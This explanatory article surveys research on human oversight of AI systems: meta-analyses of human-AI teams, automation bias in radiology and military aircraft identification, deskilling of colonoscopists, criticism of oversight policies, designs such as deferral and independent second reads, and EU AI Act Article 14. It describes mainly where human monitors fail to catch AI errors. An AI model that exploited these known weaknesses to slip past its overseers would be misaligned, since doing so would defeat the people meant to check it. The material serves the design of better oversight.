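In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was more accurate to begin with. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%, figures that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) also cites. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who know a lot about birds can tell when the AI's suggestion is clearly wrong, but people who can barely detect a fake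 review have no good way to decide when to overrule it.

The experiments were from 2020 to 2023, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. However, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated version that adds new studies as they appear, again found that combinations of people and automated systems perform better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two is better on its own.

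Supervisors are meant to prevent disasters as well as improve average accuracy. Scharre wants a person in control mainly to stop a weapon that has started attacking the wrong targets, and an experiment on hotel reviews provides little evidence about how well people would do that. A supervisor who slightly lowered a system's average accuracy could still be worth having if she prevented one disaster.

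*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80%, but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced but did not remove this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In another study, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. People also discount good advice, so telling them to trust the machine less would not solve the problem.

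Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent or still under test.

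If knowing a little about AI causes overconfidence, a short introductory course could make soldiers worse supervisors. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so participants who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public whose wrong answers could not kill anyone, though Patriot crews faced real consequences and still trusted their system too much.

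### When the supervisor's own skill fades

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published some of the first evidence that doctors' skills may fade as Bainbridge expected. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

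The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, and the later ones may have had fewer growths to find. One reason to suspect this is that doctors who used the AI in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than doctors had found without it in the earlier period. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose so much skill.

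If the loss of skill is real, it matters most when doctors are supposed to catch growths the AI misses, because they need that skill to do so. A doctor who always has the AI may find as many growths as before. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained from years of running it by hand, and that the next generation will not have that experience.

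### A person to blame

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most wrongly assume people can spot an algorithm's errors. The evidence suggests that people generally can't. Green argued that such policies do harm because they let governments justify adopting faulty algorithms by pointing to a safeguard that doesn't work. They also shift the blame for failures from the officials and companies that chose the algorithm to the employee who was supposed to check it.

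Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, raise the same concern about making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The Uber case partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's constant attention and rarely checked whether the driver was paying attention.

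Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require the agency to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The agency would also have to let the public review the evidence. Some kinds of supervision might pass this demanding test. Even a person who catches few errors may be worth keeping for other reasons, such as hearing appeals.

### Arrangements that work better

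One way to improve supervision is to have the machine refer uncertain cases to a person, who then doesn't have to watch all the time. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and a bored reviewer who checks them all catches ten. If the system instead refers only the 500 cases with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 60 of the errors, a reviewer with 20 times as long for each case might catch 48. She also sees only 440 correct decisions that she could wrongly overturn, rather than 9,900. Similarly, in the Swedish breast-screening trial, a second radiologist read only the scans that the AI rated riskiest.

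A system that relies on human help must be able to detect when it is likely to be wrong. Uber's car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact, and neural networks can be most confident about images unlike any in their training data. Enough people also have to be available to respond, as Waymo found when San Francisco lost power.

Another option is for the person and the machine to judge each case separately. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives the example of a laboratory worker who notices 80% of hazards and an AI that notices 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). But if the worker starts to rely on the AI and notices only half of the hazards it misses, 15% go undetected. If she notices only a third of them, 20% go undetected, the same as if she had worked alone. Radpour expects an AI adviser's errors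 to stay largely independent of people's lapses of attention, but the mammogram experiment suggests that this is optimistic when people see the AI's answer first.

German breast screening offers a better model. Radiologists there first judged a scan themselves, and the AI warned them if they had marked as normal a scan that it rated highly suspicious. Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI gave nearly 4,000 warnings among about 260,000 women, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About 95% of the warnings led to no diagnosis, but with only 15 warnings per 1,000 scans, radiologists could take each one seriously.

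Reviewers also need enough time to check each decision and refuse it if necessary. Someone who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can do only 96 a day. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had far less than five minutes. For faults that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised automating the response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, her advice was not to build the plant.

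An employer can test its reviewers by slipping in cases with known answers. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener which weapons were fake. Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often would destroy people's trust in it, so the employer should tell reviewers afterwards which errors came from the test.

### Article 14

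Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and overrule the system's output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

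These requirements partly answer Green's criticism because they call for overseers to have authority as well as responsibility. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no limit on how many correct decisions they may wrongly overturn. Overseers who are aware of automation bias may also still rely too much on the system.

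Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and member states agreed this year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act leaves cars to separate vehicle safety rules and excludes military systems, so Article 14 will not govern robotaxis or autonomous weapons.
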